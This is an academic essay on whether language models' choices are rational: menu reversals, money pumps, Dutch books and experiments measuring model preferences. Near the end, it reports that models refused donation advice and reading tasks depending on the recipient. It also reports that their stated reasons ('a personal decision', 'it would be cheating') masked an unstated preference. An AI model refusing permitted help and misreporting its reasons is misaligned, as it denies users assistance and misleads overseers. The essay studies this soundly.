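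$$\text{Des}(\text{send}) = \text{Des}(\text{send and stalker})\,P(\text{stalker}\mid\text{send}) + \text{Des}(\text{send and not stalker})\,P(\text{not stalker}\mid\text{send})$$

"Send" is the same proposition whether or not the user has also asked for the woman's address. The request changes only the probabilities.

This also meets Baccelli and Mongin's demand, because the theory requires the assistant to end the conversation once the chance of a stalker exceeds one in six. It doesn't help with Maurice, who already knows what he is turning down. Mamou therefore concludes that Jeffrey's theory does not settle how to describe Maurice's options.

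### Whose reasons should count

The middle column of the table depends on what the chooser cares about, and it is unclear whether a language model cares about anything. If it doesn't, no difference between prompts matters to it, but it also has no preferences that could be incoherent, and a reversal shows only that its output varies. To call a model irrational, we have to suppose that it has preferences, and we should then ask, as we would with Maurice, what it takes the difference to be. We can't learn this from its choices alone, for the reason Broome gave. A charitable guess is risky too, because some guess would usually make the choices consistent.

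When a model chooses for someone else, we can use that person's reasons to decide which differences between options matter. A traveller who asks for a hotel doesn't care which one she typed first, so by her standards a recommendation that depends on the order is defective. But if she adds a bed in a hostel dormitory to the list, she may want the assistant to infer that she is short of money, in which case switching to a cheaper hotel is good service. Neither judgement depends on what happens inside the model. This makes Broome's approach easier to accept for assistants than for people. It may be presumptuous to tell Maurice which differences he is allowed to care about, but a company can reasonably require its assistant to ignore the order of a list.

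The user's reasons won't settle every case, though, because users disagree and many experiments have no user. For example, there is no user when Anthropic asks Claude which of two tasks it would rather do, or when Wasson and colleagues ask a model which of two acts is morally worse.

In practice, the experimenter decides how finely to divide the options. Mazeika and colleagues treated an outcome listed first and the same outcome listed second as one option when they averaged over the two orders. Wang and colleagues made the same assumption when they counted cycles caused by position as incoherence. Both decisions are defensible, but they rest on judgements about what ought to matter, not on the data. Dreier's warning therefore applies to critics of a model as much as to its defenders. An experimenter who describes the options too finely may excuse the model for a reason it never had, but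 a coarse description may also lead to the mistaken charge that the model contradicted a preference it never held.

The standard for treating two options as different should therefore depend on the claim being made. If the claim is that an assistant is unreliable, the standard should be its users' reasons for distinguishing the options, which the experimenter can write down before collecting any data. A claim that the model itself has contradictory preferences must rest on the model's own reasons, and the experimenter needs evidence of them beyond the choices in dispute.

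## Whether being open to exploitation settles the question

A dispute about how finely to divide options can go on indefinitely. The money pump argument is meant to avoid that dispute by showing that a chooser with cyclic preferences ends up worse off by its own standards, whatever it values.

Suppose a model prefers Ash to Birch, Birch to Cedar and Cedar to Ash, and would pay £1 to get the better hotel in each pair. It holds a reservation at Ash, and a dealer offers it three swaps:

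1. Ash for Cedar, for £1
2. Cedar for Birch, for £1
3. Birch for Ash, for £1

The model accepts all three offers, which leaves it with Ash again and £3 less, and the dealer can start over. The blog post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) uses the name "by their fruits" because such arguments judge preferences by the choices they lead to rather than directly.

### What the pump assumes

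These three swaps work only on a chooser that doesn't look ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) requires the chooser to know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show irrationality. Wlodek Rabinowicz similarly describes the exploiter as a bookie who knows no more than the chooser.

But a model that knows the sequence of offers can work backwards. It would pay £1 to swap Birch for Ash at the third offer, so accepting the second swap would leave it with Ash and £3 less, rather than Cedar and £1 less. The model prefers Cedar to Ash, so it accepts the first swap and refuses the second, paying £1 for a hotel it likes better.

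Gustafsson's answer is the *Upfront Money Pump*, in which the dealer changes the offers:

1. Pay £1 to keep Ash and hear no more offers.
2. If the model refuses, it can swap Ash for Birch, for nothing.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap Ash for Cedar, for nothing.

At the last offer, the model would take Cedar. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to Cedar, so the model would take Birch, which it prefers. Refusing the first would then lead to Birch, so the model pays £1 to keep Ash, which it prefers to Birch even with £1 less. It could have kept Ash for nothing by refusing every offer, but it correctly predicts that it wouldn't. Gustafsson describes a longer sequence in which the chooser pays over $1,000,000.

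The argument still needs several assumptions:

- A chooser that strictly prefers one thing to another will give up at least a little to get it.
- At each step, the chooser considers only what it can still get. This excludes a "resolute" chooser that sticks to an earlier plan.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- If some preferences would force a chooser to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises.

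Because of the last assumption, it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever try to money-pump the chooser. Gustafsson says the argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But a company deciding whether to let a model spend its money would want to know how likely those effects are.

### Pumping a menu reversal

A dealer can exploit a model even if its preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose a model picks Birch from {Ash, Birch} but Ash from {Ash, Birch, Cedar}. The model holds Ash, and the dealer offers only Birch, so the model pays £1 to switch. The dealer then offers both Ash and Cedar, and the model pays £1 to return to Ash. It is now £2 poorer, and the dealer can withdraw Cedar and repeat both trades. The model never takes Cedar, but the dealer must be able to supply it for the offer to be genuine.

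Looking ahead protects this model too, since it would refuse Birch if it knew that it would later pay to switch back. But we can adapt the upfront pump. The dealer first offers the model a choice between keeping Ash for £1 and taking Cedar for free. If the model accepts neither, Cedar disappears and the dealer offers a free swap of Ash for Birch. The model foresees that it would accept the swap, so it is choosing among Birch, Cedar and Ash with £1 less. It picks Ash from those three hotels, and so pays £1 for something it could have kept for free. This assumes that the £1 doesn't change its pick and that the menu includes only the outcomes it foresees. If the menu also includes outcomes that the model could reach but knows it won't, then keeping Ash for free is also an option, and we can't tell from the original reversal what the model would do.

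Some sensible preference reversals can't be used to take money from someone repeatedly. Luce and Raiffa's diner would pay £1 to change his order from fish to steak after hearing that frog's legs were on the menu. If the waiter then told him the frog's legs had run out, he would keep the steak, because he would still know the restaurant was good.

### Whether the chooser is back where it started

The model has lost £3 only if the Ash it holds at the end is the same as, or equivalent to, the Ash it held at the start. If the Ash at the end is worth £3 more to the model, the trades were fair. The money-pump argument therefore depends on the sameness premise and can't be used to prove it.

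Gustafsson considers a version of this objection. A chooser might prefer Ash with £1 less to Birch, but prefer Birch to "Ash with £1 less, when I could have kept Ash for free". It would then refuse the first offer of the upfront pump. To stop such distinctions from excusing every sequence of choices, he adopts a rule close to Broome's, under which two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that rationality does require indifference between Ash with £1 less and Ash with £1 less when the chooser could have kept Ash for free. He may well be right, but the pump then depends on a separate judgement about what a chooser may care about.

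The rule also lets Gustafsson answer Broome's point that nobody could offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down only Rome. Gustafsson argues that Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice, not the list of alternatives. Staying at home having turned down Rome is therefore equivalent to staying at home without being a coward, and someone could offer him that alongside mountaineering. For example, he might have climbed a harder mountain last week and have nothing to prove. If he would still rather go mountaineering, he has a real cycle that a dealer could exploit.

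Anyone who insists that the two Ashes differ must also accept that the model values the difference at £3 or more. If the dealer goes round again, the third Ash must be worth at least £3 more than the second, and after a hundred rounds the last must be worth at least £300 more than the first. Maurice might pay £3 to stay at home without feeling like a coward, but he wouldn't keep paying for the same relief. At some point he would refuse a swap, and the pump would stop. If a model never refused, anyone defending it would have to identify a difference that grew with every round, and it is hard to think of a plausible one.

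### Why the total should count

Another objection is that the model has no reason to regret anything, even if the hotel is the same. When it made the swaps, it preferred Cedar to Ash, Birch to Cedar and Ash to Birch, each by more than £1, so by its own standards it bought three improvements for less than they were worth. We see a loss only if we compare the start directly with the end, and an objector could ask why that comparison should outweigh the other three.

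One answer is that the model would rather have Ash than Ash with £3 less, the only comparison nobody disputes. But the three preferences in the cycle are equally the model's own. Gustafsson's third assumption, that it is irrational to pay for what you could have kept, settles the matter. Most people will accept that assumption, but it gives someone who sees nothing wrong with the cycle little independent reason to change their preferences. The money pump also doesn't show which of the three preferences the model should give up.

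### Losing money without a cycle

A money pump does have one advantage over a forced choice, because the chooser has to pay for each swap. A model that is indifferent between two hotels should refuse to pay £1 to swap one for the other. If a model willingly pays at every step, indifference is a poor explanation of its choices.

Preferential gaps are harder to rule out. Someone who can't rank a scuba-diving holiday against a safari might swap a discounted scuba holiday for the safari, and then the safari for the same scuba holiday at full price. They have lost the discount, although neither swap went against a preference. Gustafsson calls this money pump "non-forcing" because nothing requires the person to make both swaps. If they stop at the safari, the exploiter has only exchanged one holiday for another.

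A dealer can pump even a model with a single ranking, if its answers are sampled. In the earlier example of a single Bradley–Terry ranking, Ash beats Birch 75% of the time, Birch beats Cedar 75% and Ash beats Cedar 90%. Suppose the dealer charges £1 per swap, which is too little to affect these figures, and repeats each offer in new conversations until the model accepts. Moving the model from Ash to Cedar takes ten offers on average, and the other two swaps take about 1.3 each. A full round therefore takes about 13 offers and costs the model £3. If the model instead had a cycle in which the preferred hotel won 75% of the time in every pair, a round would take four offers on average. The dealer's success is therefore not evidence of a cycle, though the number of refusals may help show whether there is one.

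### Exploiting language models

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, regard exploitability as a safety problem for models that act on people's behalf, for instance in automated negotiation. To fix it, they propose a "rationality layer" that samples the model's answers and combines them. To remove cycles, the layer records which option wins each pair by majority, then repeatedly divides the options into two groups so that as many of these wins as possible cross the division. In a cycle of three hotels, every division has one win crossing in each direction, so the margins or a tie-break must decide which hotel comes first. The resulting ranking protects the user from a money pump, but the model may never have had that ranking.

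Nobody seems to have published an experiment yet that takes a model through a cycle of paid swaps. The nearest evidence is about probabilities. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at the chooser's stated probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it failed to recognise when sentences were equivalent. Suppose a model gives two equivalent sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A bookie can sell it a £1 bet on the first for 60p, buy a £1 bet on the second from it for 50p and keep 10p whatever happens. The sameness premise is easy to defend for these bets because they pay the same amount in the same circumstances, but nothing guarantees that two hotel bookings are equivalent in this way.

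Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast stock returns, with each question in its own session, then calculated the largest profit a bookie could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This profit ranged from 0.2p to 20p for every £1 staked. In one set of answers, a model gave a 40% chance to one range of returns and 38.33% to the next, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined. By betting on each range and against the combination, the bookie would make 1.1p per £1.

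GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models. It gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so chance explains little of its incoherence. When a single query included all 14 events, the profit almost vanished. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody can trade at these prices, and that the models' responses may not correspond to their beliefs.

### Andrews's penalties

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes three penalties for testing or training models. Each is zero when the model's answers fit a coherent set of beliefs or preferences, and positive otherwise.

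| Penalty | The model's task | What the answers must fit | What the test treats as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch-book profit | estimate probabilities of related events | one probability distribution | the events and their logical relations |
| 1 − CCEI | spend a budget at various prices | one utility function for goods | the goods, whatever their price |
| 1 − E | divide money among claims that pay out in different circumstances | one probability distribution and one utility function for money | the circumstances and the money |

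The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how much of a budget the chooser seems to waste. Suppose a model has £10 to spend on fruit on each of two days.

| Day | Apple | Pear | The model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £8 |
| Tuesday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £8 |

Each day, the model spends £10 on one basket when it could have bought the other for £8. If it always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we allow the model to waste 20% of its budget, so the CCEI is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. Andrews also discusses *money pump indices*, which measure how much money an adversary could extract. A dealer who bought each basket on the day it cost £8 and sold it to the model on the day it cost £10 would make £4. These indices are positive exactly when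 the choices can't be rationalised, but they can jump when the choices barely change, which Andrews considers a drawback for training.

The calculation treats Monday's apples and Tuesday's apples as the same good. But the model buys more of whichever fruit is expensive, and it might be treating a high price as a sign of quality, as the diner did with the frog's legs. Its choices would then be reasonable, even though the penalty would still be 0.2. If we counted apples at £2 and apples at £1 as different goods, the two baskets would share no goods and the penalty would be zero.

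Andrews's theorems guarantee that when a model's answers fit, no further test of the same answers can show it to be irrational. This holds only for the options as the experimenter has described them. Andrews decides in advance that paraphrases describe the same problem, so a model commits a violation if rewording changes its answer. This rule is a sensible training target because developers usually want a model to ignore wording, but it doesn't tell us whether the model cared about the wording before training. Developers would also have to keep informative changes out of the test problems, or the penalty for changing answers would discourage inferences like the diner's.

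Showing that choices fit no utility function doesn't show that someone can exploit them, either. The online post *there are no coherence theorems* argues that writers on AI risk often support claims of exploitability with theorems that don't establish it. De Finetti's theorem, which underlies the first penalty, does link incoherent probabilities to a guaranteed loss, if the model would bet at the probabilities it states. For preferences, showing that a violation leads to a loss requires a money-pump argument, with assumptions like Gustafsson's.

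### When each trade is a separate conversation

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that how exploitable a model is depends heavily on whether the questions share a conversation. They asked three models for the probabilities of future events, such as a film getting a certain score on Rotten Tomatoes. Thirty scenarios tested three rules: equivalent descriptions should get equal probabilities, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, and a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one. When each question had its own conversation, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

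Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that persists across conversations. Consistency within one dialogue doesn't show that a model had coherent beliefs beforehand, since the model may have fitted its later answers to its earlier ones. Preferences may also behave differently from probabilities.

Suppose that each swap in the hotel pump takes place in a new conversation. The dealer remembers the earlier swaps but the model doesn't, so the model never knows the whole sequence, and Gustafsson's argument requires that it does. If each conversation has its own agent, three agents have each paid £1 for a hotel they preferred, and none of them has paid for something it could have kept for free. The dealer could even pump a model that reasons like the diner, by mentioning the frog's legs in one conversation and leaving them out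 of the next. The diner would remember what he had learned about the restaurant, but the model wouldn't have that evidence in the next conversation.

Gustafsson's argument assumes that the chooser's preferences stay the same throughout, but the model may not have the same preferences when it sees the whole sequence of offers in one prompt as it does in separate conversations. So it isn't enough to reply, as a critic could, that the argument covers every possible situation and the model only has to be able to face the whole sequence in one prompt. If the model chooses consistently once it can see all the offers, there is no cycle in that conversation to exploit. A pump spread over several conversations can show that the model is willing to pay for its choices, but otherwise it only confirms a cycle that ordinary pairwise questions would have revealed.

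A company whose model trades with its money has lost £3 after the third swap, whether one agent spent it or three did. The company could protect itself by giving each new session a record of past trades, much as Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI scientists carry an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next. With such a record, the model could at least detect, before paying for the third swap, that it was about to buy back the reservation it started with.

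## Tests that could separate the readings

All three readings can explain a menu reversal after it has happened, so collecting more reversals won't decide between them. But they predict different results when someone repeats the question or changes the menu. In one example from PrefGraph, GPT-4o-mini had to screen a job applicant with five years of Python experience and no computer science degree. Given a choice between putting the applicant on hold and arranging a phone screen, it chose the phone screen. When it could also reject the applicant automatically, it chose hold.

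If the model is incoherent, it prefers each action to the other and has no good reason to switch. If the options differ, "hold" might mean a polite refusal when nothing harsher is available, but mean keeping the applicant in the running when the employer could have rejected them. Or the model might infer from the "auto-reject" option that the employer can be choosy. The third possibility is that the model has no single strict ranking of the two actions, and something else settled each choice.

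The position of the options is an obvious possible explanation for this reversal. PrefGraph's documentation lists the actions from harshest to kindest, so the phone screen comes second of two and hold comes second of three. Yin and colleagues found that the same model had a habit of picking the second option with some colours. If the prompts used the documentation's order, that habit would be enough to produce the reversal. An experimenter should therefore start by showing each menu in every order.

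The table gives the result each view predicts for further tests, assuming the reversal survives. "Proposed" means that nobody seems to have published the test on a language model.

| Test | Incoherent | Different options | No single strict ranking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat both menus | clear, opposite majorities | clear, opposite majorities | close votes, or no rise in hold's share | run |
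| Reword "auto-reject" | reversal may vanish | reversal stays | reversal may vanish | proposed; related test run on a classifier |
| Replace "auto-reject" with a second "hold" | either result | phone screen wins | the copies share hold's votes | proposed |
| List "auto-reject" as unavailable | either result | depends on why hold changed | either result | proposed; similar test run |
| Price each action on each menu | same prices on both menus | prices change with the menu | little or no premium for either action | proposed |
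| Show both menus in one conversation | reversal in either order | depends on why hold changed | second answer may copy the first | proposed; run for probabilities |

### Repeating the menu

Suppose the model chooses hold in 10 of 100 trials when offered the pair and in 90 of 100 when offered all three actions. Neither random noise around one ranking nor a fixed mixture of rankings can produce this rise. A tie could still explain it if the model breaks ties by a rule such as "take the middle action". To check for a tie, the experimenter could improve the applicant's CV slightly, which should break the tie in favour of the phone screen on both menus.

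PrefGraph repeated each menu 20 times at temperature 0.7 and got mixed answers on only 8–12% of menus. According to its documentation, this shows that the inconsistency is structural and not noise. But the 37 reversals it found at temperature 0 involve at most 74 of 3,750 menus, or 2%. All of these could be among the menus with mixed answers, so we would need to see their repeated answers to tell whether the reversals are noise.

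Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, separated noise from menu effects more carefully. They ran every menu twice and calculated

$$y = (\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2}$$

where ΔL is the change in the log-odds between two options when a third joins them, and n₃ and n₂ are the differences between the two runs of the larger and smaller menus. Each difference contains the noise of two runs, so half its square estimates the noise in one. If the log-odds move by 0.5 and each menu's two runs differ by 0.3, y is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which corresponds to a real shift of 0.4. The estimate is reliable only as an average over many items.

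One study tested Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each label instead of writing text, on tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic. Adding one label typically changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, which was more than noise could explain. This happened even when the new label was an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. These tasks have correct answers, so the result is only weak evidence about preferences. But the study made 299,463 calls for $6.79, so cost wouldn't prevent researchers from using its method to test preferences.

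### Rewording and copying

On the different-options view, "decline automatically" should affect the choice the same way "auto-reject" does, because it means the same thing. A second copy of "hold" adds no harsher action and no information about the employer, so the model should go back to choosing the phone screen. If the model chose hold with the copy present, that would count against this view. If rewording alone removed the reversal, we would have to conclude that the model was incoherent or that it had no firm preference and its choice depended on the wording.

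Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label to see whether Jev would treat it as a separate competitor. If it had, and the paraphrase had been as strong as the original, the correct label's average probability would have fallen from 66% to about 49%. It fell only to 64%, so the two wordings mostly shared the probability that one had before. The paraphrase got about a third of their combined probability rather than half, which suggests that Jev treats the two wordings as nearly one option when they are compared with another label, but not as equivalent to each other.

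An ordinary language model was much less stable. When Rajput and colleagues listed the labels in a prompt and read the probabilities from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, adding one label typically changed the odds by a factor of two to three. The model gave identical results on repeated runs, so none of the shift was noise.

### An option nobody can choose

The experimenter could also keep "auto-reject" on the list but mark it "disabled for this vacancy". If the model had inferred from the option's presence that the employer is choosy, most of that evidence would remain and the model should still choose hold. If the option had instead changed what hold means, hold would again be the harshest action available and the model should choose the phone screen. The test therefore separates two versions of the different-options view better than it separates that view from the others. The word "disabled" may also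 suggest something new to the model, for instance that the employer wants to be lenient.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, came close to this design. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between candidates for six jobs. In the nursing example, one candidate had three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other had the reverse. The models were told that the two skills were equally important. Adding a decoy who was clearly worse than the first candidate, but not the second, generally made the models more likely to choose the first. The researchers also tried adding candidates who were better than one of the original two but had no work permit. This also tended to shift choices towards the original candidate who was worse than the new one, though less consistently.

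This is hard for the different-options view to explain. The prompt states everyone's qualifications in full, so an ineligible candidate reveals almost nothing about the others, and hiring someone else doesn't mean rejecting that person. But Valkanova and Yordanov designed the original two candidates to be equally good, so the extra candidate may have swayed a model that had no preference between them. They also gave permits to all of the weaker candidates and none of the stronger ones, so the same candidate has yet to be tested with and without a permit.

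### Pricing the difference

Let H₂ and P₂ be hold and the phone screen on the menu of two, and H₃ and P₃ the same actions on the menu of three. Suppose the model would pay £20 of the employer's money to get P₂ instead of H₂, and £10 to get H₃ instead of P₃. If it has consistent values v for all four, they must satisfy

$$[v(H_3)-v(H_2)]-[v(P_3)-v(P_2)] = £20+£10 = £30$$

So adding auto-reject must make hold worth £30 more, the phone screen worth £30 less, or some combination of the two. The experimenter can ask the model in separate conversations what each action is worth on each menu, then compare the answers with what it pays. If each action has the same value on both menus, but the model still pays £20 and £10, the different-options view fails. If the model won't pay for either action, it may be indifferent.

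Asking a model to price H₂ and H₃ separately is the most direct test of the sameness premise, because it measures how much the supposed difference is worth to the model as well as whether one exists. The pricing has to be separate because the two can't be offered on the same menu. The test works only if the model's prices agree with its choices when the option clearly hasn't changed.

### One conversation

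If auto-reject gave the model information about the employer, the order of the menus should matter. A model shown the pair first should choose the phone screen, then switch to hold when auto-reject is added. A model shown all three options first already has that information, so it should stay with hold when auto-reject is removed, as the diner kept his steak. If auto-reject changed the meaning of hold instead, the reversal should occur in both orders. A model with no preference could repeat whichever answer it gave first.

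An incoherent model could also repeat its first answer if training has taught it to sound consistent, so a reversal that persists is more informative than one that disappears. The contradictions in probability that Filbry and colleagues found mostly disappeared within one conversation, but nobody seems to have tested menu reversals this way.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Research on people gives a reason to distrust prices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the problem to experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They compared bets such as an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40, each worth $8 on average. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

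A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets like these, plus eight pairs in which one bet was clearly better. Each model chose between the bets and set a selling price for each, always in separate sessions. The experiment took 25,920 calls, with three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten samples of every question.

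If c is the share of choices that go to the safer bet and q is the probability that it gets the higher price, the inconsistency rate is

$$c(1-q)+(1-c)q$$

A model that chose the safer bet 80% of the time but priced it higher only 35% of the time would score 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. In the main format, the four models averaged 48.4% at their lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. Reasoning also made most models more consistent in Ajayi and colleagues' ladder test.

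Random answers would produce mismatches 50% of the time, split evenly between the two kinds. At the lowest settings, the models' total was similar, at 48.4%, but the split was uneven. They chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in 9.5%. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%. The models were rarely inconsistent when one bet was clearly better, so they could compare bets in general.

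The bet is the same whether the model is choosing or pricing it, so the different-options view explains little here. If a model is close to indifferent, the question might decide its answer, since "which do you prefer?" may draw attention to the chance of winning and "what is your price?" to the prize. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the famous human experiments. The design can't separate these explanations. It also can't show exactly what reasoning contributed, because the higher reasoning settings also produced answers about ten times as long on average.

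In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people gave riskier lotteries higher values when they stated those values as sums of money, but lower values when they stated them as chances of winning a fixed prize. An experimenter measuring the value of "hold" should likewise use two scales, such as pounds and hours of a recruiter's time. If a difference appeared on only one of them, it would more likely reflect the scale than the option.

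### Chains of tasks

If a task is a stable option for a model, its value should carry over when it becomes part of a larger option. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* describes a test of this on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models chose between single tasks, then between chains of two tasks, and the experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to both sets of choices. One of the twelve tasks was "do nothing", which set the zero point for the ratings.

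The sum of two tasks' separate ratings correlated with the rating of the two tasks chained together, but far from perfectly. Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above chains of those tasks. This isn't necessarily incoherent, because someone may be glad to do one job but unwilling to do two.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that could only tell harmful tasks from harmless ones would produce much the same result. Five of the tasks were harmless and mostly creative, like writing a short poem, and five were seriously harmful, like engineering a lethal virus. A better test would chain tasks that are close in value. The models never had to do the tasks they chose, and the size of their ratings changed when they answered in free text instead of a fixed format, though no task's rating changed sign.

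### Whether preferences affect behaviour

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preferences of five unnamed frontier models carry over to other situations. The models compared 72 possible recipients of donations in pairs and, separately, ranked 36 of them in one list. The two orders nearly matched, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the advice followed the preferences even more closely, at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

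This is good evidence that a recipient has roughly the same value in a menu of two as in a list of 36. Recipients ranked next to each other could still swap places, and we would expect most reversals to occur there. The question "which do you prefer?" is also so close to "which should I give to?" that agreement between the answers shows only a little more than a paraphrase test would.

Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The experiment found no significant effect on harder tasks that required tools, but it was too small to detect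 a slight one.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models' preferences affect their writing. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which the sponsor of the best entry would fund a stated outcome. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking, and other models judged the writing without knowing which. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

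The models had room to improve. When the prompt urged them to make their best effort, their entries beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. Outcomes could also matter, since entries written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated outcome. But most of the preferred and less preferred outcomes involved saving lives, and a conscientious writer might work equally hard for either. The experiment also left out the most capable models. So the result shows that these preferences do not work as incentives, but a model could still have a stable ranking that it uses only when asked to choose.

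*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' reports of their own motivation correlated with their choices, effort and performance. But it compared different tasks, and a model may report more motivation for tasks it expects to do well on, so its report may partly be a forecast of its performance. The writing experiment avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the outcome.

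### What a stated reason is worth

If we asked GPT-4o-mini why it put the applicant on hold, it might reply that hold was a fair compromise between rejecting and calling them, which would fit the different-options view. But the model would write this explanation after choosing, so the explanation can't have caused the choice and may only be the sort of thing a recruiter would say.

Slama and colleagues' data on refusals show how stated reasons can mislead. When refusing to advise on a donation, three of the models called it a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals for the recipients they liked most, but in only 51–61% for those they liked least. Whether giving is a personal decision shouldn't depend on the recipient, so the stated reasons tracked an unstated preference. In the reading task, one model said it didn't support the recipient almost exclusively when the recipient was among those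 it liked least, which looks honest. But models sometimes objected that answering would be cheating when the pattern of refusals suggested that they were refusing because of the recipient.

Knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily remove it. Valkanova and Yordanov added a warning that explained how an inferior candidate can distort a choice, gave an example, and offered advice on avoiding the error. On average, the warning made no significant difference to either model. So even if a model can describe how the menu influenced it, we can't assume that it would endorse the influence or could resist it.

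A model's stated reason for a choice is useful if it predicts the model's other responses. Suppose the model says it chose "hold" because holding an applicant is kinder when the employer could have rejected them. It should then make the same judgment in a separate conversation where it has no choice to justify. Adding "auto-reject" should also make it more likely to choose "hold" over a technical interview. The experimenter could falsely tell the model that it had chosen the phone screen from the menu of three, and ask why. If the model defended that choice just as readily, its explanation of the real choice would deserve little weight.

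Reasoning that the model writes before it answers is better evidence, because the answer depends on the preceding text. An experimenter could delete the sentence about auto-reject from the reasoning and let the model continue. If the model then chose the phone screen, that would be evidence that the sentence had influenced the choice, though we would still have to decide whether the sentence gave a good reason to treat the two holds as different options. If the model still chose hold, the sentence probably had little effect on the choice.
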